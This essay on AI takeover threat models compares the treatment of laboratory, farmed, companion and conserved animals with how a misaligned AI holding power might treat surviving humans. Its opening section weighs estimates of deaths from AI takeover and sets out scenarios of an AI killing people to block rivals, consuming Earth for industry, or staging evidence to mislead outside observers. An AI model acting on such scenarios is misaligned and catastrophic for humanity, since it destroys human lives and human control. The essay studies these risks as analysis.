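# How humans treat laboratory, farmed, companion and conserved animals, and what it suggests about humans kept by a misaligned AI

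## Why a misaligned AI might keep humans alive

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers, and people in general, want. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry most about such a system becoming able to take power from humanity and keep it. Most of their debate is about whether anyone would survive. A smaller part is about where survivors would live, whether they could have children, and how long the AI would keep them.

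Nobody has observed a misaligned AI keeping humans alive, but there is a long record of how humans treat animals they have nearly complete power over. Humans keep mice for research, cows for milk, dogs for company and rare antelopes to prevent their extinction, and they treat these groups very differently from one another. If the reason for keeping an animal explains much of how humans treat it, the reasons an AI might have for keeping people are a clue to how it would treat them.

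### Death as a side effect

In most accounts, a powerful AI that kills people does so without hating them. Energy and raw material help with almost any goal, so an AI with full power and no interest in people would expand its industry until the planet became unlivable. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the AI might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for fuel and material. Collecting most of the sun's output in space would also freeze the Earth. The AI might also kill people deliberately, because people who have built one such machine could build a rival to it.

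Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this kind of indifference in the documentary *iHuman*, for which the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei interviewed him between 2016 and 2019, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. He said that humans love animals but do not ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. He thought that AIs acting on their own behalf would, by default, treat humans the same way. His example concerns wild animals that happen to live where the road will go. Farmed animals and pets are in a different position because people want them.

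Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, the expected death toll would be about half of the people now alive, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. The first figure is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, so it combines futures in which everyone dies with futures in which few do. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

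Greenblatt argues that sparing people would take very little of an AI's time or resources. Keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving the Earth would probably use under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually command. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning scanned brains that run as software, might use a trillionth. Even a very faint motive to keep people around could therefore be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a faint motive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive fails anyway, because the AI might be in too much of a hurry, several AIs might be racing one another, or the AI might never get around to it, much as human organisations neglect tiny priorities that would take almost no resources. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance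 that a faint motive exists and suffices. After allowing for the possibility of a much stronger motive, he arrives at a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone.

Most of the remaining deaths in his total come from the takeover itself, since killing people might help an AI win or stay in power. A few come from the chance that the AI actively wants people dead. A weak preference for sparing people would prevent few of these deaths.

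Greenblatt counts as dead anyone the AI uploads who would have objected on reflection, and anyone it changes into an extremely different person without informed consent. His survivors therefore exclude people the AI has remade to suit its preferences. He would still count people living in a shelter on a ruined planet as survivors, and he mentions this outcome as compatible with a very small motive to keep humans alive.

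Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think all of this is far too hopeful. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", because the AI would consume the Earth for resources to pursue some goal. They do not claim certainty, and they give no figure to compare with Greenblatt's.

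The disagreement is almost entirely over the 85% probability that an AI would have some motive to spare people, rather than over the resources that sparing them would take. One reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the probability of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15%. With that number, the same multiplication gives people only about a one-in-ten chance of surviving the expansion. No experiment has yet settled which probability is right.

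### Reasons for sparing people

Curiosity is the motive with the most prominent backers. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who did early work on the neural networks behind modern AI, said that AIs would be "super interested in us" as long as they did not understand life and civilisation (*AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, The Hindu, 2017). Elon Musk founded his company xAI on a similar idea. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", and in 2026 he still argued that such an AI would find people more interesting than rocks.

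Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, answered that the AI would compare people with everything else it could make from the same energy, not just with rocks. If it did keep them, it might rework them to be as interesting as possible, which they might not enjoy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Taking the AI's Perspective* that an AI that wanted only simple explanations for what it observed could build machines to generate puzzles and then reveal the answers, far faster than any human could. Schmidhuber himself, in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, expects some AIs to stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but he told The Hindu that in the long run they would care much more about one another.

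In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued that machines would keep people and treat them kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He made the argument in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper later reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. He thought the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

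Later versions of the argument are less optimistic. Greenblatt allows that an AI might spare people to keep human allies through a transitional period. *Living with AGI*, a 2025 essay, describes people barely surviving, and only as "tightly managed pets or biological insurance". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) expected a superhuman mind to have plenty of uses for components of roughly human ability, but he did not think they would be flesh and blood. He imagined some of them so devoted to a single task that a person of his day with the same devotion would be put in a mental hospital. In the film *The Matrix*, machines live off the energy of human brains, but Schmidhuber points out that a brain yields about thirty watts and that keeping its owner alive takes much more. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to nearly every use an AI might have for people,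 arguing that thriving humans are rarely the most efficient means to anything.

An AI might also be fond of people. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told TIME that human babies are a precedent for a much more capable being looking after the interests of a weaker one. Others compare humanity to the parent instead. Musk has said that he would tell Grok, xAI's model, "that's your daddy".

In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the second version by noting that parents look after their offspring in nearly every mammal and bird species, whereas offspring rarely look after their parents. In humans that habit grew out of long childhoods, group living and grandparents who helped to raise children, none of which an AI is likely to share. Biology gives more support to Sutskever's version, because parental care is common. But evolution rewarded that care over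 a very long time, and Sutskever was himself asking how anyone could imprint something similar on a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a botched attachment could be worse than none. The AI might keep people alive against their will or, as many owners do with pets, stop them from reproducing and give the last generation a modestly comfortable home.

An AI might instead want to preserve people as part of the Earth's history, without caring much for any one of them. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, argues that sparing the biosphere would be prudent, because the AI will know far more later than it does now and might then want the biosphere back. Resurrecting an ecosystem would probably take a lot of resources, and resurrected humans would have less reason to trust whoever had wiped them out. The letter asks the AI to spare the biosphere as a whole, but doesn't specify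 how many people that requires or how they would live. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that conservation-minded humans might well edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature if they could, and that an AI with a similar drive might preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to be more palatable.

In this debate, kindness means giving some weight to what existing, weaker beings want. Greenblatt thinks an AI might well have a little of it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that most ways of caring slightly about people would not lead to lives those people would recognise as good.

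The last reason is that others might trade with the AI to keep humans alive, even if the AI doesn't value them itself. Greenblatt suggests that an AI spreading through space could meet aliens who cared about human survival and would trade for it. He also includes acausal trade, a bargain between parties who never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Only a small fraction of such parties would need to care about humans, since keeping them alive would take so few resources.

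Pressure could work the same way as payment. An AI that expected to meet stronger civilisations might spare its makers for fear of how those civilisations would judge it. Vinge paraphrases a similar rule from the mathematician I. J. Good as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", and adds that most of his friends did not believe in it because the payoff is so hard to spell out. A payer many light years away also could not easily check how people were faring, and the AI could stage the evidence.

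### The comparison with animals

Butler's letter in *Canterbury Pieces* already made the comparison with animals. He wrote that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off tame than wild. He based this on the claim that people in his time treated their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep "on the whole, with great kindness".

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, made the remark that comes closest to the modern worry. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about an early mobile robot, quotes him as saying that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

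Butler and Minsky both drew comparisons with animals that people are fond of. Vinge considered a wider range, writing that extinction might not be the scariest possibility and telling his readers to "think of the different ways we relate to animals". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in a passage reproduced by Quotewise, grants that the analogy is imperfect but calls it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine". That is a fair description of its value, though an AI may lack the instincts that make people treat animals more kindly, as well as those that make them treat animals more harshly.

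Vinge's plural is useful because human power over an animal predicts very little about how the animal lives. A broiler chicken and a spaniel are both entirely under human power, but they spend their days very differently. Describing the difference requires three terms. A keeper is whoever controls where a being lives, what it eats, whether it breeds and when it dies. The keeper motive is the keeper's reason for keeping the being alive: knowledge, product, company, preservation, or the being's own good. The valued feature is whatever about the being serves that motive, such as a measurement for a laboratory, a yield of milk for a dairy farmer, a bond for a dog's owner, or a lineage for a zoo's breeding programme.

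The third term matters most, because a keeper has a reason to protect the valued feature and no comparable reason to protect the rest of the animal's life. A farmer who wants eggs can replace one hen with another and lose nothing. Someone attached to a particular dog cannot replace it the same way, so the dog is safer, at least while the attachment lasts. A breeding programme needs the line to continue but may need each animal for only a few years.

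The table pairs each kind of animal-keeping with the AI motive it most resembles. It has no row for payment or pressure from third parties, because an AI acting for someone else would protect whatever that party valued, which could be any of the features listed.

| Animals kept | Keeper motive | Valued feature | AI motive it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory animals | Knowledge | A measurement | Humans as a source of information |
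| Farmed animals | Product | A yield | Humans as producers or workers |
| Companion animals | Company | A bond | Attachment to humans |
| Animals in conservation programmes | Preservation | A lineage | Humans as part of Earth's history |
| Sanctuary animals | The animal's own good | The animal's own life and wants | Kindness |

The pairing is a hypothesis. If it is right, keepers with the same motive will deny their animals much the same things in rich and poor countries, even where they could afford to do otherwise. If treatment depends more on wealth, law or local custom than on motive, then knowing why an AI kept people would do little to help us predict how it would treat them.

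## Which freedoms a kept animal can have or lose

Comparing a laboratory mouse with a pet dog requires a list of the things a keeper can grant or withhold. Most existing lists come from farming and go back to a 1965 report on intensive livestock farming by a British government committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell. According to *A Critique of FAWC's Five Freedoms* (McCulloch, 2012), the committee said that every animal should be free to get up, lie down, turn round, stretch its limbs and groom itself.

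Brambell (1967) argued in *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology* that an animal can suffer even if it grows fast or lays plenty of eggs, which defenders of intensive farming commonly denied. He pointed out that active people who have to sit still for a while also put on weight, and nobody takes this as a sign of contentment. He also repeated his committee's view that intensive farmers are totally responsible for an animal when they have total control over it, which may include its space, diet, light and company from birth to slaughter.

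### What welfare standards cover

The Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, developed Brambell's five movements into the Five Freedoms in 1979. The first four are freedom from hunger and thirst; from discomfort; from pain, injury and disease; and from fear and distress. The fifth is freedom to express normal behaviour, which requires enough space, proper facilities and company of the animal's own kind. The Five Freedoms are now the most widely used animal welfare framework in the world.

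A farmer could largely meet all five freedoms for an animal that never mates, never leaves the barn and dies young. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee, the council's successor, acknowledged in *Education, Communication and Knowledge Application in Relation to Farm Animal Welfare* (2011) that its definition of welfare puts no explicit moral value on the length of an animal's life. It noted that many people think a healthy animal loses out when someone kills it early, while many others think it loses very little because it cannot imagine the future as humans can. The freedoms also only partly cover beak trimming, castration and tail docking. The pain counts against the farmer, but once the wound has healed, the loss of the body part counts only if the animal still suffers from it.

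McCulloch judges the Five Freedoms sufficient for analysing welfare, but because they are ideals, they don't help in deciding how much hunger or fear is acceptable.

*The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) describes a more detailed method. It dates from 1994, and since 1997 New Zealand has required ethics committees to use it when they review animal experiments. An assessor looks at an animal's nutrition, physical environment, health, and interactions with its surroundings, other animals and people. The assessor uses these to infer the fifth domain, the animal's mental state, such as hunger from a poor diet, boredom from a bare cage, or comfort from familiar company. Welfare ultimately depends on these feelings. Mellor and colleagues count sexual activity and the care of young as sources of pleasant experience, so a keeper who prevented both could in principle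 make up for it with better food and more to explore. They treat agency, an animal's conscious pursuit of its own goals, in much the same way.

In *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model*, Hampton, Hemsworth and colleagues (2023) accept the model as a checklist but object to using it for scores. Nobody can measure an animal's feelings directly, so panels estimate them, and few published studies explain how the researchers chose the panel. The paper cites a score of 4D for shooting wild camels from the ground. The 4 is the rating for suffering before death, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the D is the rating for suffering caused by the killing method, on a scale from A to H. The score did not include the years the camel would otherwise have lived.

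*Farm Animal Welfare in Great Britain* (2009), a report by the Farm Animal Welfare Council, proposed judging an animal's life as a whole. Every farm animal should have "a life worth living" from its own point of view, and a growing number should have a good life. According to a summary in *Recent Reports and Comments* (2010), published by the British animal welfare charity UFAW, an animal without a life worth living would be better off dead. A life worth living requires that good experiences outweigh bad ones over the animal's lifetime, and that any suffering be necessary, proportionate and minimal. The keeper must also meet the animal's needs and provide some of its wants, meaning things that improve its life but that it could do without.

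The council's example of failure was a broiler chicken, a bird raised for meat, that goes lame between its second and fourth week and gets worse until it can no longer reach food or water. Such a bird spends about half its life in pain. The council counted the pain against the farmer, but not the fact that broilers typically live only six weeks, so a short life can pass the test if it is pleasant enough.

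Under all three standards, a keeper can do well while deciding whether an animal breeds, when it dies, whether it may ever leave and what its descendants will be like. The committee's 2011 report does mention breeding, in terms of whether an animal's genes suit its surroundings, but a farmer can improve that match by breeding different animals instead of changing the barn. Brambell called cutting hens' beaks to stop them from attacking one another a "vile practice". He also suggested changing the animal when he wondered why so few breeders had tried to produce hens that were docile as well as good layers.

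These gaps are understandable in rules written for farms, since few farms could operate if the animals were free to leave. But the gaps are a serious problem for anyone comparing farms with laboratories, homes and zoos.

### The nine freedoms

The table lists nine freedoms that between them cover the gaps. Most of the examples come from Brambell's address and UFAW's summary.

| Freedom | What it gives the animal | An animal without it |
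|---|---|---|
| Provision and care | Food, water, shelter, and treatment when it is ill | A broiler too lame to reach its feed |
| Room to move and to leave | Space for normal movement, and a way out | A cockerel in a cage too low to stand up and crow in |
| Chosen company | Companions it prefers, and distance from others | A veal calf alone in a box |
| Mating and raising young | A mate, offspring, and time to rear them | A caged hen whose keeper removes every egg |
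| An intact body | All the working parts it was born with | A pig with a docked tail |
| An unaltered inherited form | A body and temperament that no keeper has redesigned by breeding | A pedigree dog from a line bred for looks at the expense of health |
| Control over one's own day | Its own decisions about when to eat, rest and explore | A hen whose keeper lengthens the hours of light to make it lay |
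| A full lifespan | As many years as its health allows | A healthy broiler that goes to slaughter at six weeks |
| Security against the keeper's change of mind | Protection that lasts even if the keeper's wishes change | A healthy pet whose owner can give it up at any time |

Wild animals do not have all nine freedoms either. Most get no care when they are ill, and many die young, so a good keeper can give an animal things it would not have had in the wild.

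An intact body and an unaltered inherited form are separate entries because keepers take them away by different means. Trimming a beak changes one hen, while selective breeding, which means choosing which animals reproduce to get the traits the farmer wants, changes all the hens in later generations without wounding them. It is harder to say who has lost something through selective breeding, because an individual bulldog never had a longer muzzle and has to be compared with its ancestors.

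A freedom counts as reliably sacrificed when nearly all keepers of one kind withhold it, across countries, including keepers who could afford to grant it. The last condition separates motive from poverty. If poor dairy farmers took calves from their mothers and rich ones did not, money would be the better explanation, and a richer keeper might be expected to behave better. If rich farmers did it too, the more likely explanation would be that the cows are kept for milk. A practice that is universal in one country and rare in another also fails the test, because law or custom could explain it. "Nearly all" has no exact threshold, so borderline cases need judgement.

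### Finding out what animals want

People drew up these lists, and an animal may not care about everything on them. The simplest way to find out is to offer it a choice, for example between two kinds of floor, and record where it spends its time. This shows only which floor it prefers, and it may dislike both or barely notice the difference. Researchers therefore also make animals work for what they choose. Compassion in Food Business, which works with food companies on animal welfare, explains that what an animal will work for can show what it needs and wants.

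*Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001) measured how hard sixteen farmed mink would work to reach different resources. Each mink could leave its home cage for seven compartments. One held a shallow pool of water, others held such things as a second nest, toys or a raised platform, and one was empty, in case the mink simply wanted more space. To enter a compartment, the mink had to push open a door that the researchers weighted with up to 1.25 kilograms. The mink worked hardest to reach the pool. When the researchers shut them out of it for a day, the stress hormone cortisol in their urine rose about as much as it did after a day without food. Farms do not normally give mink water to swim in, and generations of breeding in cages had not removed the wish for it.

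Animals sometimes work for food even when the same food is free. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading, after Jensen's (1963) experiment, *Preference for bar pressing over "freeloading"*. Jensen trained about two hundred rats to press a bar for food pellets, then also gave them a dish of the same pellets. Many of the rats kept pressing. Rats with more training pressed more, so habit explains at least part of the result, and the pressing isn't clear evidence that they liked earning their food. They may also have been checking that the bar still worked, in case the dish ran out. Domestic cats are a well-known exception and mostly eat the free food.

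*Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom* (Schmidt, 2015) describes a much crueller experiment that gives better evidence that control matters. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steve Maier gave two groups of dogs the same electric shocks. Dogs in one group could end the shocks for both groups by pressing a panel, while the others could do nothing. The dogs with the panel recovered quickly. The others later showed learned helplessness, a tendency to give up in new situations where they could have helped themselves. Since the shocks were the same, the difference must have come from having control over them.

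All of these methods require something that a researcher can present to an animal. Researchers cannot present a longer life, or a promise that the keeper will not change his mind, so these methods can hardly test two of the nine freedoms.

A keeper can prevent some wants from arising by removing whatever would prompt them. Brambell compared a hen in a battery cage with a cockerel in a low one. The hen never feels the urge to brood, because the farmer takes away her eggs. The cockerel feels the urge to crow but has no room to do it properly. Brambell expected the hen to be under much less stress. If he was right, a keeper can take away a freedom with very little suffering, as long as the animal never comes to want it. That leaves open whether the hen has lost anything.

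### Whether liberty matters apart from welfare

Which freedoms a kept animal can have or lose depends on the difference between welfare and liberty. Welfare is how well a being's life goes for it, meaning its health, its feelings and whether its wants are satisfied. A being has liberty when no one else confines or directs it, whatever the effect on its welfare.

Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argues that liberty matters to most animals only as a means to welfare. He starts with two imaginary people. One is Truman Burbank, from the film *The Truman Show*, who has good friends and a loving wife but does not know that they are actors and his whole life is a television programme. The other is a woman who grew up as a slave and wants above all to serve her master. Most people think that both would be better off free, even though Truman enjoys his life and the slave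 gets what she wants.

Cochrane argues that Truman and the slave are harmed because someone else has decided what their lives are for, even though they are content. He explains that this harms them because both are capable of autonomy, which he defines as the capacity to form, revise and pursue one's own idea of a good life.

Cochrane sees little evidence that fish, frogs, rats or cats can reflect on their desires or choose new goals, though they have desires and act on them. He thinks a child bred, raised and trained to be a gymnast is obviously harmed, because others have forced a way of life on her. In his view, a horse bred, raised and trained for show-jumping is harmed only if the training is violent, the stable unsuitable or the work dangerous.

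Animals still have strong claims to more space. Cochrane thinks polar bears and elephants need so much that very close confinement always harms them. He also thinks great apes, whales and dolphins may turn out to be autonomous, and that, as a precaution, states should ban keeping and using them.

Other philosophers hold that an animal does well when it lives as its species naturally lives. Cochrane objects that a stag that loses a fight for mates may die painfully of its injuries, even though it behaved exactly as stags do. This is a good objection to the view that natural behaviour is always good for an animal. It does not refute the weaker claim that natural behaviour is a clue to what an animal wants, which is roughly what the mink experiment found.

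Schmidt accepts, for the sake of argument, that liberty may be only a means to other good things. He objects to the idea that a keeper can therefore skip liberty and supply those things directly. The keeper would have to know what they are, but animals cannot tell us, individuals of the same species differ, and a grown pig wants different things from a piglet. A wide range of options helps to cover what the keeper failed to foresee. This matters more for general rules than for single animals. One cat may be happy never to leave the house, but that doesn't justify locking every cat indoors. Schmidt adds that having control is good for animals, as the shock experiment suggests.

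Schmidt's own example of a better arrangement is Tommy, a dog on the street where he lived as a student in Santiago de Chile. A family fed and housed Tommy but let him come and go as he liked. He barked at cars, had friends among the other dogs and visited the neighbours. Schmidt thinks Tommy had a better chance of a good life than pet dogs with less freedom. One example is not enough to establish that, and roaming exposed Tommy to traffic. Schmidt allows for such trade-offs by treating freedom as a presumption that a keeper may override, for instance to spare an animal suffering.

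In practice, Schmidt and Cochrane agree on much, including that today's intensive farming is indefensible. They disagree about animals that are confined but not obviously suffering. Schmidt would stop people from keeping horses in stables, while Cochrane would regulate the stables if the horses were doing badly there. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, a reply to Cochrane, goes further than Schmidt and argues that any being capable of agency has an interest in liberty, and that a right to be free should protect it.

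Both arguments favour liberty for beings that make long-term plans, but Schmidt's depends more on what the keeper knows. Cochrane holds that a keeper who takes over such a being's life harms it even if it never finds out and has everything it wants. Schmidt's reasons apply to people too, since people change over the years and tend to underestimate how much they will. But much of his case assumes that the keeper doesn't know what its captives will want. A keeper that could question people, and predict their wishes better than they could themselves, would have less reason to leave them options just in case. His point about control would still hold, and so would all of Cochrane's argument, which bears on whether captivity harms humans more than it harms animals.

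### Domination by a kind keeper

A kind keeper may leave an animal almost entirely alone. If the two were people, the political philosopher Philip Pettit would still object to this as domination, because the keeper could interfere at will, even if it never did.

Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied this idea to Minsky's remark that people would be lucky if machines kept them as pets. He was writing against the hope that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would be acceptable so long as it was friendly. His argument runs as follows:

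1. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make.
2. Power is arbitrary unless something forces its holder to respect the interests and opinions of the people affected, and those people can effectively contest its decisions.
3. People under domination are unfree, even if nobody ever interferes with them.
4. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices, and people could neither contest its decisions effectively nor overthrow it.
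5. So people would be unfree under such an AI, however well it treated them.

A kind owner dominates a dog in this way. The owner may give it the run of the house, but can take that freedom away at any time. Sparrow is willing to call that slavery. He concludes that research which might lead to superintelligence should stop, because even a friendly AI would dominate humans in the same way.

He also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test". In a free society, citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, because none of them is at another's mercy. People living under a superintelligent AI would have good reason to flatter it and to worry about displeasing it, much as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them. The test depends on people judging their own position accurately, and Pettit assumes they mostly do. It works less well for people who have never known any other life.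 Cochrane's contented slave might not fear her master even though she is still a slave.

Sparrow rejects the objection that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary because it would interfere only when this was good for people. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. A government's power is compatible with liberty when citizens can challenge its decisions and remove it if it will not listen. He sees more merit in an AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it, but such an AI could stop asking whenever it chose.

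A harder case is an AI guaranteed never to want to act against people's interests. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of ideas about liberty. He answers that people would still be subject to the AI's will, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Their freedom would be safe only if the AI could not act against them, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would count as an agent. Fixing the AI's motives permanently would also be dangerous, because it might have started with a mistaken idea of people's interests.

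Much of this is persuasive whether or not one agrees with Pettit. People who depend on a keeper's goodwill can lose everything if that goodwill ends. They have trouble making plans, and they waste effort staying in favour. These are ordinary harms to welfare, and they are worse under a misaligned AI than under the friendly one Sparrow had in mind, since a misaligned AI might be sparing people for a reason that has little to do with their good.

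However, nearly all of those harms disappear if the AI is guaranteed to be benevolent. Its goodwill cannot end, and people who know this have no reason to flatter or fear it. The remaining objection is Pettit's claim that being in someone's power makes a person unfree even if that power is never used to interfere with them. People who think of freedom as the absence of actual interference will reject that claim, so for them Sparrow's argument fails in this case. Sparrow suspects that the popularity of their view is partly self-serving, since much of the funding for research on friendly AI comes from organisations that already have great power over their users. Even if he is right, that does not show that the view is wrong.

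The argument also applies more easily to people than to the pets in Sparrow's comparison. Schmidt doubts that animals have any reason to care about a power that nobody uses. *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* takes the opposite view and makes freedom from human domination the basis for a political community that includes animals.

The law also limits a pet owner's power. In England and Wales, Cochrane notes, the Animal Welfare Act has required keepers since 2007 to provide suitable housing, adequate food and protection from pain. A dog cannot bring a complaint under the Act, but a neighbour can report its owner. An AI that had taken power over all of humanity would face no such outside check unless other AIs or distant civilisations were strong enough to object.

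## Animals kept for research

A laboratory keeps a mouse to measure something, and the measurement is worth little unless other researchers can trust and repeat it. Suppose a researcher gives a drug to ten mice and nothing to ten others, and the treated mice end up with smaller tumours. The drug may be the cause, but if the groups also differ in ancestry, age, diet or cage temperature, any of those could be the cause instead. Researchers therefore make the mice and their living conditions as alike as they can.

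### How a measurement shapes a mouse's life

Breeders make an inbred strain of laboratory mice by mating brother with sister for at least twenty consecutive generations, until the mice are nearly identical genetically. *All You Can Feed*, a review of laboratory mouse diets, calls such animals the most suitable for reproducible results. Since the early 1980s researchers have also been able to alter particular genes, so a mouse may carry a defect they chose, such as a mutation that damages its memory.

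Staff have to tell nearly identical mice apart, and often check which genes each one inherited. According to the European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024), laboratories usually do both at once by testing the tissue left over from marking the animal. About five-sixths of these samples come from a hole punched in the ear, and the rest from a clipped toe. The Commission classes this sampling as non-invasive because the laboratory would have marked the mouse anyway.

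European law requires a mouse cage to have at least 330 square centimetres of floor, a little over half a sheet of A4 paper, and to be 12 centimetres high. Several mice may share it. American guidelines recommend about 97 square centimetres for each mouse heavier than 25 grams. Wild mice range over several cubic metres inside a building, or up to hundreds of square metres in a field. In the laboratory, a timer controls the light, commonly with twelve hours on and twelve off, and a thermostat holds the room between 20 and 26°C, which is comfortable for staff but chilly for a mouse without a nest. *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that rodent housing has mostly followed standardisation and human convenience, and notes that laboratory mice readily burrow when given something to burrow in.

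Researchers kill most of these animals on a date or at a stage of disease chosen in advance. Many measurements require removing tissue, such as a tumour to weigh or a brain to slice, and the results are easier to compare if all the animals die at the same point. A healthy laboratory mouse can live for two years or more, but one that survives an experiment is a poor subject for the next because its history might affect the result. Reuse appears to be rare. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) records 8.08 million uses in the European Union and Norway in 2023, of which 7.97 million were first uses. Britain's Animal and Plant Health Agency, APHA (2026), kills its animals at the end of a study except in field research, and rehomes them only in exceptional cases. It says this is because of the nature of the experiments and the infectious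 agents involved.

Horses in British laboratories are an exception because laboratories use the same animals repeatedly. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) count 12,101 experimental procedures on horses, but only 100 horses and other equids were new to research that year. The main procedure was drawing blood to make products that laboratories use. A horse remains as valuable after giving blood, so its keeper has a reason to keep it alive, whereas a mouse is usually of no further use once its study ends.

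### How many animals, and how many go unused

In 2023, laboratories in the EU and Norway used 7.97 million animals that had not been used before, including 3.56 million mice and 2.77 million fish. The total was 9.6% lower than in 2018. Great Britain counts procedures instead of animals and recorded 2.54 million in 2025, the lowest number under its current law, which dates from 1986. Creating or breeding genetically altered animals accounted for 48% of these procedures.

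Nobody knows how many animals American laboratories use, because the Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research. Carbone (2021), in *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories*, estimated the number of rats and mice from the records of sixteen large research institutions, where they made up 99.3% of the mammals used. Laboratories nationwide reported using about 780,000 mammals covered by the Act. If the same proportion held nationwide, they also used about 111.5 million rats and mice a year.

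The estimate is very sensitive to the percentage. It would be about 195 million at 99.6%, and about 28 million at 97.3%, the lowest share at any of the sixteen institutions. An earlier estimate by other researchers put American use of all animals at 14.6 million in 2015. Carbone finds that hard to believe when the sixteen institutions alone reported 5.6 million rats and mice. But his sample contains no companies, which may use a different mix of species, and his figure includes breeding animals and young that nobody ever experimented on. His estimate is the best available, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

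The APHIS *Annual Report Summary* (2026), from the US Department of Agriculture's inspection service, lists 751,355 laboratory animals covered by American law in 2025. Laboratories held 121,381 of them without using them. The report records pain that the laboratory did not minimise in 48,436 animals, about three quarters of them guinea pigs and hamsters.

A surplus animal is a healthy one that its keeper has no use or room for, and research produces them in large numbers. Hobson (2024), in *EU-wide animal research statistics, 2022*, reports that breeders and laboratories in the EU and Norway killed 9.57 million animals in 2022 without using them in any procedure, slightly more than the 9.24 million they did use. Four fifths of the unused animals were mice. Not all were surplus by this definition, since some were ill or had finished breeding, and about one in six supplied organs or tissue.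 Many of the rest were the wrong sex, had the wrong genes, or were extras bred to make sure there would be enough.

Much of the waste results from how genes are inherited. If a study needs mice with two copies of an altered gene and each parent carries one, on average only one pup in four will qualify. If the study needs two such genes, inherited independently, one in sixteen will qualify, and if it also needs males, one in thirty-two. Breeders can sometimes avoid this by using parents with two copies each, but the European Commission points out that using parents with only one copy may spare them harm. Between 2017 and 2022, the number of conventional animals killed unused fell by 29%, while the number killed in maintaining genetically altered lines rose by 42%, and the total hardly changed.

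Germany also kills many surplus laboratory animals, though it is rich and has strict animal protection law. *Over 3 million animals used in experiments*, a summary of official German figures by the campaign group Doctors Against Animal Experiments, gives 1.11 million surplus animals killed in a year when laboratories used 1.33 million in experiments.

### What a better cage changes

The inbreeding and the planned death plainly serve the measurement, but it is less clear that the bare cage does. *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents* (Cait, Cait and colleagues, 2022) combined 214 studies of 6,495 mice and rats. Conventional cages are typically about the size of a shoebox and contain little beyond food, water and bedding. Each study compared animals in these cages with animals whose cages also had additions such as running wheels, nesting material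 or objects to gnaw and explore. The paper excluded studies in which the animals in bare cages were also more isolated, so loneliness cannot explain the results.

In most of the studies, researchers gave animals a disease or its symptoms and then measured how badly they fared. Animals in conventional cages did worse on all five conditions. Cait and colleagues measured the gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual animals vary. A gap of 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one. The gap was 0.71 for cancer, 0.72 for cardiovascular disease, 0.87 for stroke, 0.91 for signs of anxiety and 1.24 for signs of depression.

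In the 38 studies that recorded deaths, an animal in a conventional cage was 48% more likely to die at any given time than one in a better cage. In the smaller number of studies that allowed the calculation, better housing lengthened median survival by about 9%. That is more than researchers have achieved in rodents with resveratrol or metformin, two well-known candidate drugs for extending life.

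The underlying studies have weaknesses. Only about a third reported that the people assessing the animals did not know which cage they came from, and many treated cagemates as independent cases. Nine small studies reported implausibly large effects on disease, which suggests that some small studies with unremarkable results were never published. The effect on disease was still medium to large without those nine, and the data on deaths showed no sign of this bias. The meta-analysis could not establish which improvements help most, partly because two thirds of the studies did not properly describe the conventional cage.

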